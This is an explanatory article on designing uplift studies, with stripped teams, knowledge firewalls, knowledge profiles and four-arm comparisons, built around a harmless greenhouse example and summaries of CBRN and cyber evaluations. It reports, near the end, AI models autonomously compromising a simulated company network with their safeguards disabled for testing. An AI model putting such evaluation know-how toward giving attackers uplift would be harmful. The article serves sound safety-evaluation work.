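# Stripped-team and knowledge-firewall exercises for measuring cross-domain AI uplift

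## What stripped teams and knowledge firewalls measure

Stripped-team and knowledge-firewall exercises are experiments that measure how much an AI system helps people with a task when they know one of the fields it requires but lack another. They are part of the wider practice of testing AI models for misuse, which deals largely with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with computer intrusion. Some such attacks require specialists from two or more fields, and many would-be attackers have specialists from only one. If AI can stand in for the missing specialists, more people can carry out these attacks, even if a real specialist would learn nothing new from the model.

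Evaluators use "uplift" to mean the change in what people achieve when they have a given AI system, compared with the same people without it. People without the system can still use the ordinary internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) counts only the gain over public tools such as a search engine. Uplift here can be zero or negative, although the word suggests improvement. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find no improvement. Cross-domain uplift is uplift on the part of a task that requires knowledge from a field unfamiliar to the team.

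There is some reason to expect this part to behave differently from the rest. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of AI and biological risk, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This is an expectation, not a measurement. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a small example from ordinary office work, in which a software engineer directed AI agents in roles that a whole squad would normally fill. The agents covered gaps in the engineer's training and raised the level of work one person could competently deliver, but did not replace deep specialist judgment. The case fits that expectation, but one engineer in one company cannot show how large the effect is.

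### The greenhouse

A harmless task can have the same structure. For example, plant scientists who cannot program must build and run a greenhouse in which sensors control the water, vents and lamps, and bring a crop to a set yield. Plant science is the held field, the one the imitated attacker knows, and software is the missing field, which the attacker lacks.

The control rules require knowledge from both fields. A plant scientist knows that seedlings suffer when humid air stands still overnight, and a programmer knows how to make a vent open when a reading crosses a threshold. Neither can decide alone how long the humidity may stay high before the vent opens, or whether a single odd reading should count. Diagnosing problems also takes both kinds of knowledge, because wilting leaves may be caused by a badly chosen temperature, a faulty sensor or an error in the code.

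Some of what a programmer would bring to that problem is tacit knowledge, which people usually gain by practice and can use without being able to state it fully. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term with the remark, quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, that "we can know more than we can tell". Much of the argument over AI and misuse is about whether a model can pass such knowledge on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one attempt to test for it, using multiple-choice questions intended to be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field. All the models tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among PhD-level experts, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. However, somebody must already have put an answer into words for it to appear in a multiple-choice question, so the test probably measures obscure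 knowledge more than tacit knowledge.

An experiment on mathematics tutoring bears more directly on Polanyi's idea. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had 456 people without tutoring experience write replies to pupils' mistakes. Some received guidance drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Others received guidance that a language model had derived from records of tutoring conversations, including expert replies. The model's guidance brought the novices closer to the experts than the interview-based guidance did. The task involved only writing, so the finding may not extend to manual work. Even so, it means that an evaluator has to have someone try the task, rather than list what specialists say they know, check the list against a model, and treat the remainder as out of reach.

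### Why an ordinary expert red team is the wrong instrument

Red teamers usually do this testing. In expert red teaming, as *Reality Check* (2025) describes it, professionals with expertise in misuse or the underlying subject simulate sophisticated attacks to find a system's deep weaknesses. This is a good way to discover that a model can give dangerous help at all. Gupta and colleagues agree, but add that red teaming alone gives no stable basis for deciding whether access to a model helps a whole population of non-experts, relative to a baseline.

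A comparison group without AI would meet their objection, but it would not fix another problem, which is the make-up of the team. Suppose a full team, with real specialists in every field the task needs, takes on the greenhouse. The plant scientists choose the climate, the engineers write the code, and the crop reaches 95% of the set yield without AI. AI can then add at most five points. An evaluator who reports five points of uplift has measured correctly but learned almost nothing about plant scientists working without engineers, who might have gone from a dead crop to a full one with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this problem among its ceiling effects: experts who already perform a task almost perfectly have little room to improve, and their flat scores are no evidence about anyone else.

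A harder task would give the full team room to improve, but its engineers would still write the code. Any gains would be faster or broader work in fields the team already covered, so the exercise would not test whether AI can supply a field the team lacks.

Red teamers have long known that a team has to match its adversary. *Red Team Methodology*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, says that no single red team is likely to have the knowledge and skills to model every attacker, and suggests combining teams until their skills suffice. But each specialist added makes the team less like an attacker who knows only one field. The guide mentions the problem of too much knowledge once, noting that red teams carry what they learn from one assessment into the next, and that this sometimes interferes with the question they are trying to answer.

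### Two ways to make the gap

The evaluator therefore has to deliberately create a gap in the team's knowledge, either by changing who is on the team or by limiting what its members may use.

An evaluator forms a stripped team by leaving out the specialists in one field. In the greenhouse exercise, only plant scientists take part, so they have no colleague to ask when the vent controller fails, and nobody has to pretend to lack knowledge.

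With a knowledge firewall, people who know the missing field stay on the team, but rules and barriers let them use only what the imitated attacker would know or could find. A participant working under these rules is a constrained expert. For example, a horticultural engineer who has programmed climate controllers for years may use all her plant science, but for the code she may use only what the AI returns or what a plant scientist could find with an ordinary search. If she sees why the program crashes, she has to leave the fault alone until one of those sources leads her to it.

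Members of a stripped team really do lack the knowledge being tested. People who do not know software ask vague questions about it, believe wrong answers and fail to notice when a step is missing. Those failures determine much of the result, and people who know software probably can't imitate them reliably. The advantage of a knowledge firewall is that it can use participants who are skilled in the attacker's role. An experienced red teamer can keep to an attacker's point of view for days and may already hold the clearance that sensitive material requires. They can also explain afterwards at which step the AI's advice went wrong, whereas a plant scientist on a stripped team may never find out why their greenhouse failed.

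A stripped team can give misleading results if its members have skills they are supposed to lack. A botanist may have taught herself to write scripts for her data, for example, without the evaluator checking. Recruiting whoever is convenient makes this problem worse. Interviewees for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, noted that practical limits may push organisations to use their own employees, or only people with a security clearance. Staff of an AI company may have more technical skill than many attackers, and cleared participants may know far more about the subject. Removing specialists can also leave a team short of labour. If a careless evaluator takes two engineers out of a team of five, the team may do badly because it has too few people, even if the missing knowledge matters little.

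The risk with a firewall is that knowledge of the missing field leaks to the team by a route the imitated attacker would not have. The horticultural engineer cannot forget what she knows, and it may shape the questions she asks the AI without her noticing.

The Nth Country Experiment, which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory began in 1964, combined elements of both designs. It tested whether a state with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon from open literature alone. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the declassified record, the laboratory gave the job to young physicists with recent doctorates. Like a stripped team, they knew physics but not weapons design. Their restrictions resembled a knowledge firewall. They had to avoid classified information, and the committee that oversaw them could communicate with them only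 in writing, so that its members' facial expressions would not reveal whether they were on the right track. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three and produced a design that the laboratory counted as a success.

The result of that experiment depended partly on the team's strength in physics, the field it held. When a listener at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, who edited the summary report, suggested that they could not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. The experiment also had no second team with different resources, so it showed that people could cross the gap but not how much any particular aid had contributed.

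### How both differ from a novice trial

Most published studies of AI uplift in biology have used novices, people without expertise in any of the fields the task needs, with mixed results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with participants who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Chan and colleagues summarise a larger randomised study of 153 people, in which mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though there were modest gains in intermediate progress. On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited bioscience training performed at or above expert level with AI. Chan and colleagues report that these participants were about four times as accurate as a group with only the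 internet.

Developers still run such trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small one that tested whether Beam helped people with no scientific or technical education more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. It also says the study was not statistically significant and had a large outlier, so the evidence for that conclusion is weak.

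None of these results carries over to an attacker with expertise in only one of the two fields. Chan and colleagues think that users with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. If so, a flat result in a novice trial may conceal a large uplift for single-field teams. A high result may instead overstate their uplift. For example, AI may greatly help people who know neither plants nor software to run the greenhouse by telling them when to water, but plant scientists would gain nothing from that advice.

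Gupta and colleagues' own study set an upper limit on what its 527 participants could know about a domain and, in every domain except the nuclear one, a lower limit as well. For the chemical part, participants needed at least one college-level course in or near chemistry but could not have completed a degree in it. These limits define a beginner far more carefully than the word "novice" does. But they apply to one domain at a time, and the study measures how far AI helps a beginner in that domain. It did not require participants to have real command of one field and lack it in another, which is the combination that a stripped team or a firewall is meant to reproduce.

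### Randomised studies and three kinds of validity

Uplift compares people with AI to the same people without it, but one team cannot attempt a task for the first time under both conditions. A randomised uplift study instead compares different teams assigned by chance. For example, the evaluator recruits forty teams of plant scientists and randomly assigns twenty to an arm that gets the AI system and twenty to an arm that works with ordinary search. Random assignment tends to even out skill, motivation and luck between the arms, so a difference in yield larger than chance would produce is evidence of the AI's effect. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run studies of this type. Of the 16 studies they discussed, all but one were randomised, and the number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Stripping and firewalls determine who is in each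 arm and what they may use, and the comparison can also include full teams.

Whether the answer deserves belief depends on what Paskov and colleagues sort into three kinds of validity. (*Principles and Guidelines* adds statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the numbers can bear the claim.)

Construct validity is the extent to which a study's participants, treatment, setting and measures correspond to the abstract ideas they stand for. A plant scientist who has never programmed corresponds closely to the idea of "an attacker who lacks software", while a constrained expert does so only as long as the firewall holds. Likewise, the yield does not measure software if a team can reach it by watering by hand.

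Internal validity is the extent to which the assumptions needed to identify a cause hold within the study. The most common threat is that someone in the no-AI arm uses a chatbot on their phone. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Changing the model partway through the study similarly weakens internal validity if some teams use the old version and others use the new one.

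External validity is the extent to which an effect validly measured in a study holds for other people, contexts and outcomes. Both designs start at a disadvantage here because evaluators cannot recruit real attackers, and the students, professionals and experts who take their place have different motives and constraints. Paskov and colleagues also found that steps which strengthen one kind of validity often weaken another. An evaluator who keeps the plant scientists in a supervised room for two days without phones can be fairly sure who used the AI, but also takes away the weeks of trial and error that a real attacker might have.

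## Choosing the attacker, the comparison groups and the estimate

Before recruiting anyone, an evaluator has to decide which attacker the teams represent, especially what that attacker knows. "Someone who lacks software skills" is too vague because it covers both a plant scientist who has never programmed and one who writes short scripts, and an AI system would probably help them by different amounts.

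### The knowledge profile

A knowledge profile makes the description precise enough to recruit for. The evaluator lists the steps of the task and marks each one according to whether the attacker already holds the knowledge, could find it in open sources, or lacks it because it is tacit. For the greenhouse, a short profile might look like this:

| Step | Knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the temperature, humidity and light | Held | Plant scientists do this routinely |
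| Connect the sensors, vents and pumps | Findable | Suppliers publish wiring guides |
| Write the control program | Findable | Tutorials for similar systems include working code |
| Find the cause when something goes wrong | Missing and tacit | Engineers recognise many faults from experience |
| Adjust the climate as the crop matures | Held | This is ordinary growing skill |

If a step seems to need two marks because it mixes the two fields, as the control rules do, the evaluator should split it.

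The hardest mark to assign is "findable", because it depends on who is looking. Suppose the vents open when humidity reaches 80% and close as soon as it falls to 79.9%. They will flap open and shut all night. The fix is to close them at a clearly lower humidity than the one that opens them. Engineers call this hysteresis, and anyone who knows the word can find working code in a minute. A plant scientist who searches for a vent that keeps opening and closing may get pages of advice about faulty motors. AI may help most at this kind of step, since a user can describe the symptom and get back the term. To check the mark, the evaluator can ask two or three plant scientists outside the study to find the answer with a search engine in half an hour. This is safer than asking an engineer whether the answer would be easy to find.

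The profile also shows which steps limit the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models some attacks as chains in which every step has to succeed. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose plant scientists have a 90% chance of completing each of four greenhouse steps but only a 20% chance of finding the cause of a fault. Their overall chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or about 13%. If AI raises each greenhouse step to 95%, the overall chance rises to only about 16%, compared with about 39% if AI raises fault-finding alone to 60%.

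This arithmetic holds only if the difficult step can't be avoided. When either of two routes would work, Anterola and colleagues use a different formula, in which the attempt fails only if both routes fail. A team that can water and ventilate by hand has a second route, so it may never need the missing field. An evaluator who finds such a route in the profile has to block it in the task or accept that the exercise will measure less than it seems to.

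### The rest of the attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a possible attacker using six attributes: knowledge, technical sophistication (here meaning skill with AI models), organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and a profile consists of one tier from each.

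Zhang bases the case for the scheme on a reading of twelve AI developers' safety policies. Magic described its cyber attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and several did not describe an attacker at all. Microsoft's policy mentions an expert with "PhD level education in related fields", which comes close to the attacker that a stripped team represents, but Microsoft does not specify how closely related the fields must be. Two developers can therefore seem to measure the same risk when they have different attackers in mind and, as Zhang notes, are measuring uplift from different baselines.

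The knowledge attribute has five levels, from lowest to highest: *Uninformed*, *Aware* (knows the concepts and can follow a protocol), *Educated* (can plan an approach), *Skilled* (carries out the work and troubleshoots alone) and *Authoritative*. Zhang's matrix has one row for knowledge, but a cross-domain exercise needs one for each field, because the contrast between the fields defines the attacker. The greenhouse attacker is Skilled in plant science and Uninformed, or at most Aware, in software. Averaging the two levels would give an Educated attacker who could partly do both jobs and would ask the AI different questions.

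The remaining attributes determine practical features of the exercise. Organisational capacity sets the size of the team, and Zhang's lowest tier is one person or a group of two to four who do everything themselves. Infrastructure determines whether the team starts with a working university greenhouse or only what anyone can buy. Financial capacity, which ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, limits spending on equipment and AI. Time horizon ranges from less than a day to more than six months. An evaluator who wants to imitate an attacker with three months, but can keep volunteers for only two days, should state the mismatch before the study begins, when nobody knows the result. Zhang compares a completed profile to the pre-analysis plans that medical researchers and economists write for the same reason.

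Evaluators need to take particular care over participants' skill with AI when the missing field is software. On Zhang's scale, a Basic user types prompts into an existing interface, an Intermediate user runs a model on equipment they control, and an Advanced user builds programs around models, which requires knowing how to program. Plant scientists who lack software therefore have to be Basic users or close to it, because otherwise they would have some of the knowledge the exercise is meant to exclude. With the fields reversed, engineers who lack plant science could be Advanced users and might get much more out of the same model. The two uplifts would then differ partly because one group is better at using AI, and the evaluator could not attribute the difference to the fields themselves.

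People also become better at using AI over time. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that evaluators often fail to separate how well people do with AI now from how well they would do after a few more years of practice. A study measures the first, but a developer deciding on a release often wants to know the second. To estimate that, an evaluator can train the stripped teams to use the AI before they start, provided the training teaches nothing about software that the attacker would not know.

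### A threshold about replacing specialists

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is close to the question behind a stripped-team exercise. A model meets the threshold if it would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise that such a weapon requires. Anthropic's policy, which Zhang quotes, gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the relevant attackers. These teams already have experts and lack only a rare kind of specialist. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

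In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. Outside reviewers of the published evidence thought the conclusion was probably right but were uneasy about how much it depended on the judgment of a few people. By their reading, the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any preliminary third-party assessment of these risks.

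Their other complaint concerns the AI budget, which matters in the design of any AI arm. In one automated test, Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on a task and allowed the model a million tokens (units of text). The reviewers estimated that those tokens cost about $50 and that the humans had received between two and ten times the model's resources. Even an attacker in Zhang's lowest financial tier could afford several times as much AI. The AI budget should therefore be based on the attacker's profile. Otherwise the exercise may find little uplift because the teams ran out of tokens.

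Expert ratings of a model's answers also do not show how much the model helps people, however many experts take part. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, even though plans written with a model's help sometimes received ratings equal to an expert's for the quality of their instructions. Good advice adds little if people could have found it anyway or cannot act on it. To learn whether a model replaces a specialist, the evaluator has to compare teams that have the specialist with teams that have the model.

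### Four arms

That comparison has four arms, since teams are either full or stripped and work either with or without the AI system. Below, F stands for a full team, S for a stripped team, 0 for no AI and 1 for AI. The scores are invented averages on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means the greenhouse runs by itself and reaches the set yield.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full team (plant scientists and engineers) | F0 = 6 | F1 = 6.5 |
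| Stripped team (plant scientists only) | S0 = 3 | S1 = 4.5 |

Four estimates follow from these averages:

- Expertise gap = F0 − S0 = 6 − 3 = 3 points
- Uplift of stripped teams = S1 − S0 = 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points
- Share of the gap filled = (S1 − S0) / (F0 − S0) = 1.5 / 3 = 50%
- Field-specific uplift = (S1 − S0) − (F1 − F0) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 point

The expertise gap is what engineers add to the team when nobody has AI. The uplift is what AI adds for plant scientists working alone, and the share is the uplift divided by the expertise gap. In this example, AI closes half the gap but has not replaced the engineers, since S1 is still 1.5 points below F0. The uplift could therefore be large enough to worry about before a threshold based on replacement is crossed.

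Some of the 1.5 points may come from general help, such as planning time, writing up records or checking arithmetic, which AI would also give a team with software engineers. Full teams gained half a point from AI. If stripped teams received the same general help, the remaining 1.0 point, a third of the expertise gap, came from AI supplying the missing software expertise.

The field-specific uplift also equals the drop in what engineers add to a team's score when both kinds of team have AI. Engineers add 3 points without AI and 2 points (F1 − S1) with it, a drop of 1 point. The two calculations always give the same result because their formulas contain the same four terms in a different order.

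Subtracting the full teams' gain assumes that general help adds the same number of points to both kinds of team, which may not be true. Engineers can ask the AI sharper questions about code and spot its mistakes, so full teams might gain 2 points where stripped teams gain 1.5. The field-specific uplift would then be −0.5, even though plant scientists without engineers had become much more capable. A low or negative figure is evidence about how the AI helps, but it is no reason to think the attacker poses less risk. S1 and S1 − S0 matter more for assessing the risk from single-field attackers.

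Field-specific uplift also depends on the scale. Suppose teams scoring 3, 4.5, 6 and 6.5 have a 2%, 10%, 40% and 55% chance of reaching the set yield. On this probability scale, AI adds 8 percentage points for stripped teams and 15 for full teams, so the field-specific uplift changes from +1.0 point to −7 percentage points. The share of the gap filled falls from 50% to 21%. Both calculations are correct, so the evaluator has to choose before the study which scale corresponds to the harm in question. Otherwise it would be easy to pick the scale that gives the more welcome answer.

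The evaluator can randomly assign access to AI among the stripped teams and among the full teams, but can't randomly assign people's expertise. If the teams with engineers come from a more motivated company or a better university, the expertise gap will include that difference too. A better method is to recruit groups of plant scientists first, then randomly assign each group either an engineer or another plant scientist as a colleague. Experiments at the research institute RAND and at Procter & Gamble also included teams of different make-up with and without AI.

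### Small gaps and score ceilings

The share of the gap filled is the easiest estimate to explain to a board or a minister, but it is also the most prone to large errors. It is a ratio, so when the gap is small, even a small error in measuring the gap can change the estimate a lot.

In an easier greenhouse, with F0 = 6, S0 = 5.5 and S1 = 5.75, the share would again be 50%. But if the teams in the stripped arm without AI averaged 5.9 by chance instead of 5.5, the gap would shrink to 0.1, the uplift would become −0.15, and the share would be −150%. In the original example, the same error of 0.4 would have moved the share from 50% to about 42%.

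A formula shows the general pattern. Let G be the gap, R the share filled and s the standard error of each arm's average, meaning the typical size of its chance error. If the arms are independent and G is large compared with s, the standard error of the share is roughly

√(1 + R² + (1 − R)²) × s / G

With s = 0.4 and R = 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points when the gap is 3. For a gap of 0.5 the formula gives 98 percentage points, but the approximation is no longer valid at that size. An evaluator should therefore report the gap and the uplift in points first, with their margins of error, and give the share only if the data clearly rule out a gap near zero. A small gap is still a finding, because it suggests that the task did not need the missing field very much or that open sources supplied it.

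Field-specific uplift avoids this problem because it has no denominator, but it combines the chance errors of four averages. With s = 0.4, its standard error is 0.8, compared with less than 0.6 for the simple uplift. The example's field-specific uplift of 1.0 point would be hard to distinguish from zero, so an evaluator who cares about this estimate needs more teams.

Score ceilings cause an error that more teams will not remove. Suppose the task is easy enough for full teams to score 8.8 without AI. On a scale that stops at 9, AI can raise their average by only 0.2 points, even if it helped them as much as in the original example, where the gain was 0.5. The evaluator then subtracts 0.2 instead of 0.5 and credits the missing 0.3 points to software. This makes AI look more like a substitute for engineers than it is. If the scale is too coarse at the bottom, stripped teams whose greenhouses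 all fail score 1 with or without AI, even if the AI brought some of them much closer to a working system. A pilot with a few teams of each kind will show whether F0 and S0 are well inside the scale. In the example, F0 = 6 leaves full teams 3 points of room.

### If there is no money for four arms

Most evaluators will want to run one fewer arm, and F1 is the best one to drop. Without it, they can't measure the field-specific uplift or tell how much of the 1.5 points was general help. They can recover part of this information by scoring the control program and the plant care separately. If AI raises the control program score but leaves the plant care score unchanged, general help is an unlikely explanation.

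Dropping F0 loses more information, because it is the only arm that tests whether the task needs the missing field. The stripped teams would still rise from 3 to 4.5, but we wouldn't know how well teams with engineers would have done. If full teams also scored 3, then either the task was too hard for everyone or engineers were of no use in it, and the uplift would not show whether AI can replace them.

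Without S0, the evaluator knows that plant scientists with AI reach 4.5 and full teams reach 6. That shows how far the plant scientists fall short of specialists, but they might have reached 4.5 with a search engine. The Nth Country Experiment had the same limitation. Without S1, the exercise does not address its question, because it measures only the value of engineers and what AI adds to a team that already has them.

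Another way to save money is to use the same teams twice. Gupta and colleagues had one group plan without a model on the first day and revise the plan with a model on the second. Two other groups worked only on the first day, one with a model and one without. This design separates help with making a plan from scratch ("generative uplift" in their terms) from help with improving an existing plan ("revisionist uplift"). The distinction matters for single-field teams because a plant scientist who has already struggled with a vent controller for a day knows what to ask the model, but may also have built the whole system around a mistake.

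The design's weakness is that no group revised its plan without a model on the second day, so the measured improvement includes whatever people would have gained from sleeping on the problem and trying again. An evaluator who borrows the design should add some stripped teams that revise with search alone. Teams cannot use AI on the first day instead, because they would carry what they had learned from it into the second.

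### What to compare the AI with

"Without AI" could mean no outside help at all, the internet without AI, or an older AI system that everyone already has. The choice changes S0 and therefore every estimate that uses it.

Comparing against a control group with neither AI nor internet access gives the largest uplift estimate but the least useful one, because almost any attacker can use a search engine. The control group usually has internet access but no AI, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues, so the comparison shows what AI adds to the resources people had before it. Some company thresholds require this comparison. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold specifies the counterfactual "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two cyber thresholds don't specify one.

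An internet-only arm is becoming harder to run. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so the evaluator has to block them. It can also be hard to recruit volunteers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in an earlier study that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. When it repeated the experiment, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Becker and colleagues think this probably lowered their estimate of AI's benefit, since the people who stayed away were likely to be those who gained most. They also suspect that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who took part.

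Those who do agree to work without AI may be somewhat out of practice. The essay *cyborg evals* argues that software engineers now depend so heavily on language models that a job which took them eight hours in 2024 might take twenty without AI today, though these figures are illustrative. If the effect is real, it lowers S0 and makes the uplift look larger than it would have a few years ago. It also lowers F0, probably by more, because engineers are among the heaviest users of AI. The expertise gap would then look too small and the share filled too large.

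Comparing the new AI with an older model avoids much of this, because every participant gets to use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this method. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

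Two features of the pilot suit a stripped-team exercise. The common task lets the evaluator compare teams directly, without judging whether one team's job was harder. Measuring the time taken to reach a given performance also avoids the ceiling of a score, provided that teams in both arms reach that performance. But METR studied people doing AI research, so the speed-up does not show whether the newer model would help someone who lacked expertise in a field the task required.

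Comparing a new model with an older one measures how much the new one adds. A developer needs this measurement when deciding whether to release a model whose predecessor attackers already have. But small increases can accumulate unnoticed. If each of five successive models adds 0.3 points over the one before, no single study will look alarming, even though together the models add 1.5 points, half the expertise gap in the greenhouse example. An evaluator who uses this comparison should therefore keep one old model as a fixed reference across studies. An open-weight model is the practical choice because users can download and keep it, while a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

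### AI working alone

The remaining comparator is an AI-alone arm, in which the system gets the same task, tools and budget as the stripped teams but no human help. When the missing field is cyber, this arm now belongs in the design from the start, although it was once an unlikely part of an uplift study.

The reason is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI had built it with stronger security controls than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished,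 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

The conditions favoured the models in some respects. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public would get. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. An exercise that uses this result as its AI-alone arm would have to use the same model in S1, with the same safeguards disabled. Otherwise the difference between the arms could come from the safeguards rather than from the people.

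Even when the conditions match, an AI's result on another task is a poor substitute for running it on the exercise's own task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, included challenges on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so an evaluator could not have reliably predicted its performance even from the difficulty labels.

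Comparing the AI-alone score with S1 shows what the team contributes. If stripped teams do clearly better than the AI alone, their knowledge of the held field is helping, and the result applies to attackers who know that field. If the two scores are about the same, the people are mostly passing the work to the AI. Knowing the held field then makes little difference, so the evaluator should worry about a much wider group of attackers. If the AI alone does better, the teams are making the results worse, perhaps by overruling correct advice that they do not understand. S1 then understates what a team could achieve once it learned not to interfere.

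If the task requires physical work, as the greenhouse task does, the evaluator can run the AI on only the control program, with a simulated greenhouse, and compare it with the stripped teams on that part. Alternatively, assistants can plant and prune exactly as the AI instructs. They must not correct instructions they can see are wrong, and they should know as little as possible about plants or software.

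## Leaving one field out of the team

A stripped team should differ from a full team only in that nobody on it knows the missing field. Leaving out a specialist often changes other things too. The team may have fewer people, less practice with AI, or members who were weaker from the start. Any of these can lower its score, and an evaluator who overlooks them will attribute the whole drop to missing expertise.

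### Screening in both fields

A CV lists paid work, so it is a poor guide to what a candidate knows about the field the team is meant to lack, though a fair guide to the field it keeps. A plant scientist, for example, is unlikely to mention that she programmed her aquarium lights in her spare time. The evaluator should therefore also test candidates, setting a minimum score in plant science and a maximum score in software, both based on the attacker's knowledge profile.

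An experiment at the consulting firm BCG suggests how much unlisted skill can matter. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes how BCG consultants attempted data science tasks in spring 2024, some with GPT-4 and some with ordinary web resources. As a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI. On the coding task, consultants without AI scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists and those with AI scored 14 points below, so AI closed 49/63, or 78%, of the gap. Some consultants had said beforehand that they were comfortable with coding, which their job titles would not have shown. For them, AI closed 91% of the gap, reducing it from 56 points to 5. The figure must therefore have been below 78% for the other consultants, who are the ones who resemble an attacker who can't program.

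A multiple-choice test will still let some hidden programmers through. Suppose it has 20 software questions with four options each, and the evaluator admits plant scientists who get at most 8 right. People who guess every answer will pass about 96% of the time, but people who know five answers and guess the rest will still pass 46% of the time. A short practical exercise, such as predicting what ten lines of code will do, helps identify people who can program.

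Candidates can also learn from the test itself. If a question mentions hysteresis, a plant scientist picks up a term she would otherwise have had to find. The evaluator can avoid this by describing problems in everyday language, adding questions from unrelated fields and never giving out the answers. Candidates should not learn that a low software score gets them a paid place, because some would fail on purpose.

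When screening fails, the resulting errors are hard to detect afterwards. In the four-arm example, stripped teams have invented average scores of 3 without AI and 4.5 with it. If one stripped team in five contains a hidden programmer and performs like a full team, those averages rise to 3.6 and 4.9. The expertise gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, and the uplift from 1.5 points to 1.3. Both figures are now too low for attackers who lack software skills, yet the share of the gap that AI closes barely changes, from 50% to 54%.

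Screening can also be too strict. Plant scientists who cannot write a spreadsheet formula may avoid computers altogether, and so may use AI badly. If the attacker in the profile can write a formula, the participants should be able to as well.

### Knowledge distance

Two candidates can fail the same software test even though one works in a field closer to software. A crop modeller who uses equations all day will probably follow an AI's explanation of a control program more easily than a field botanist. Researchers call the gap between a person's own field and the field the task needs "knowledge distance".

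Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, report an experiment with AI at a large British company. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, identify the company as IG, a financial technology firm, and describe the three groups who took part. Web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's website, were the specialists. Marketing staff did related work but did not usually write such articles. Data scientists and software developers did unrelated work. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it in full, and the researchers randomly assigned some people to use the company's own AI tool.

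Without AI, the web analysts wrote clearly better outlines than the other two groups. With AI, all three groups' outlines were statistically indistinguishable. For the full articles, marketing staff with AI again came close to the web analysts, but the technology staff did not. The researchers call the point where AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall".

Interviews suggested a reason. The technology staff could not tell which parts of the AI's draft were good. They valued brevity, as they would in technical documents, so they cut the text below the best length for search engines and removed the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because Candelon and Bojinov say these people were highly capable with AI tools.

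The same thing could easily happen in the greenhouse. Suppose the AI writes a program that opens the vents at 80% humidity and closes them at 70%. A botanist may think the difference is a mistake, set both numbers to 80, and bring back the fault the AI had avoided. A crop modeller might first ask why the numbers differ.

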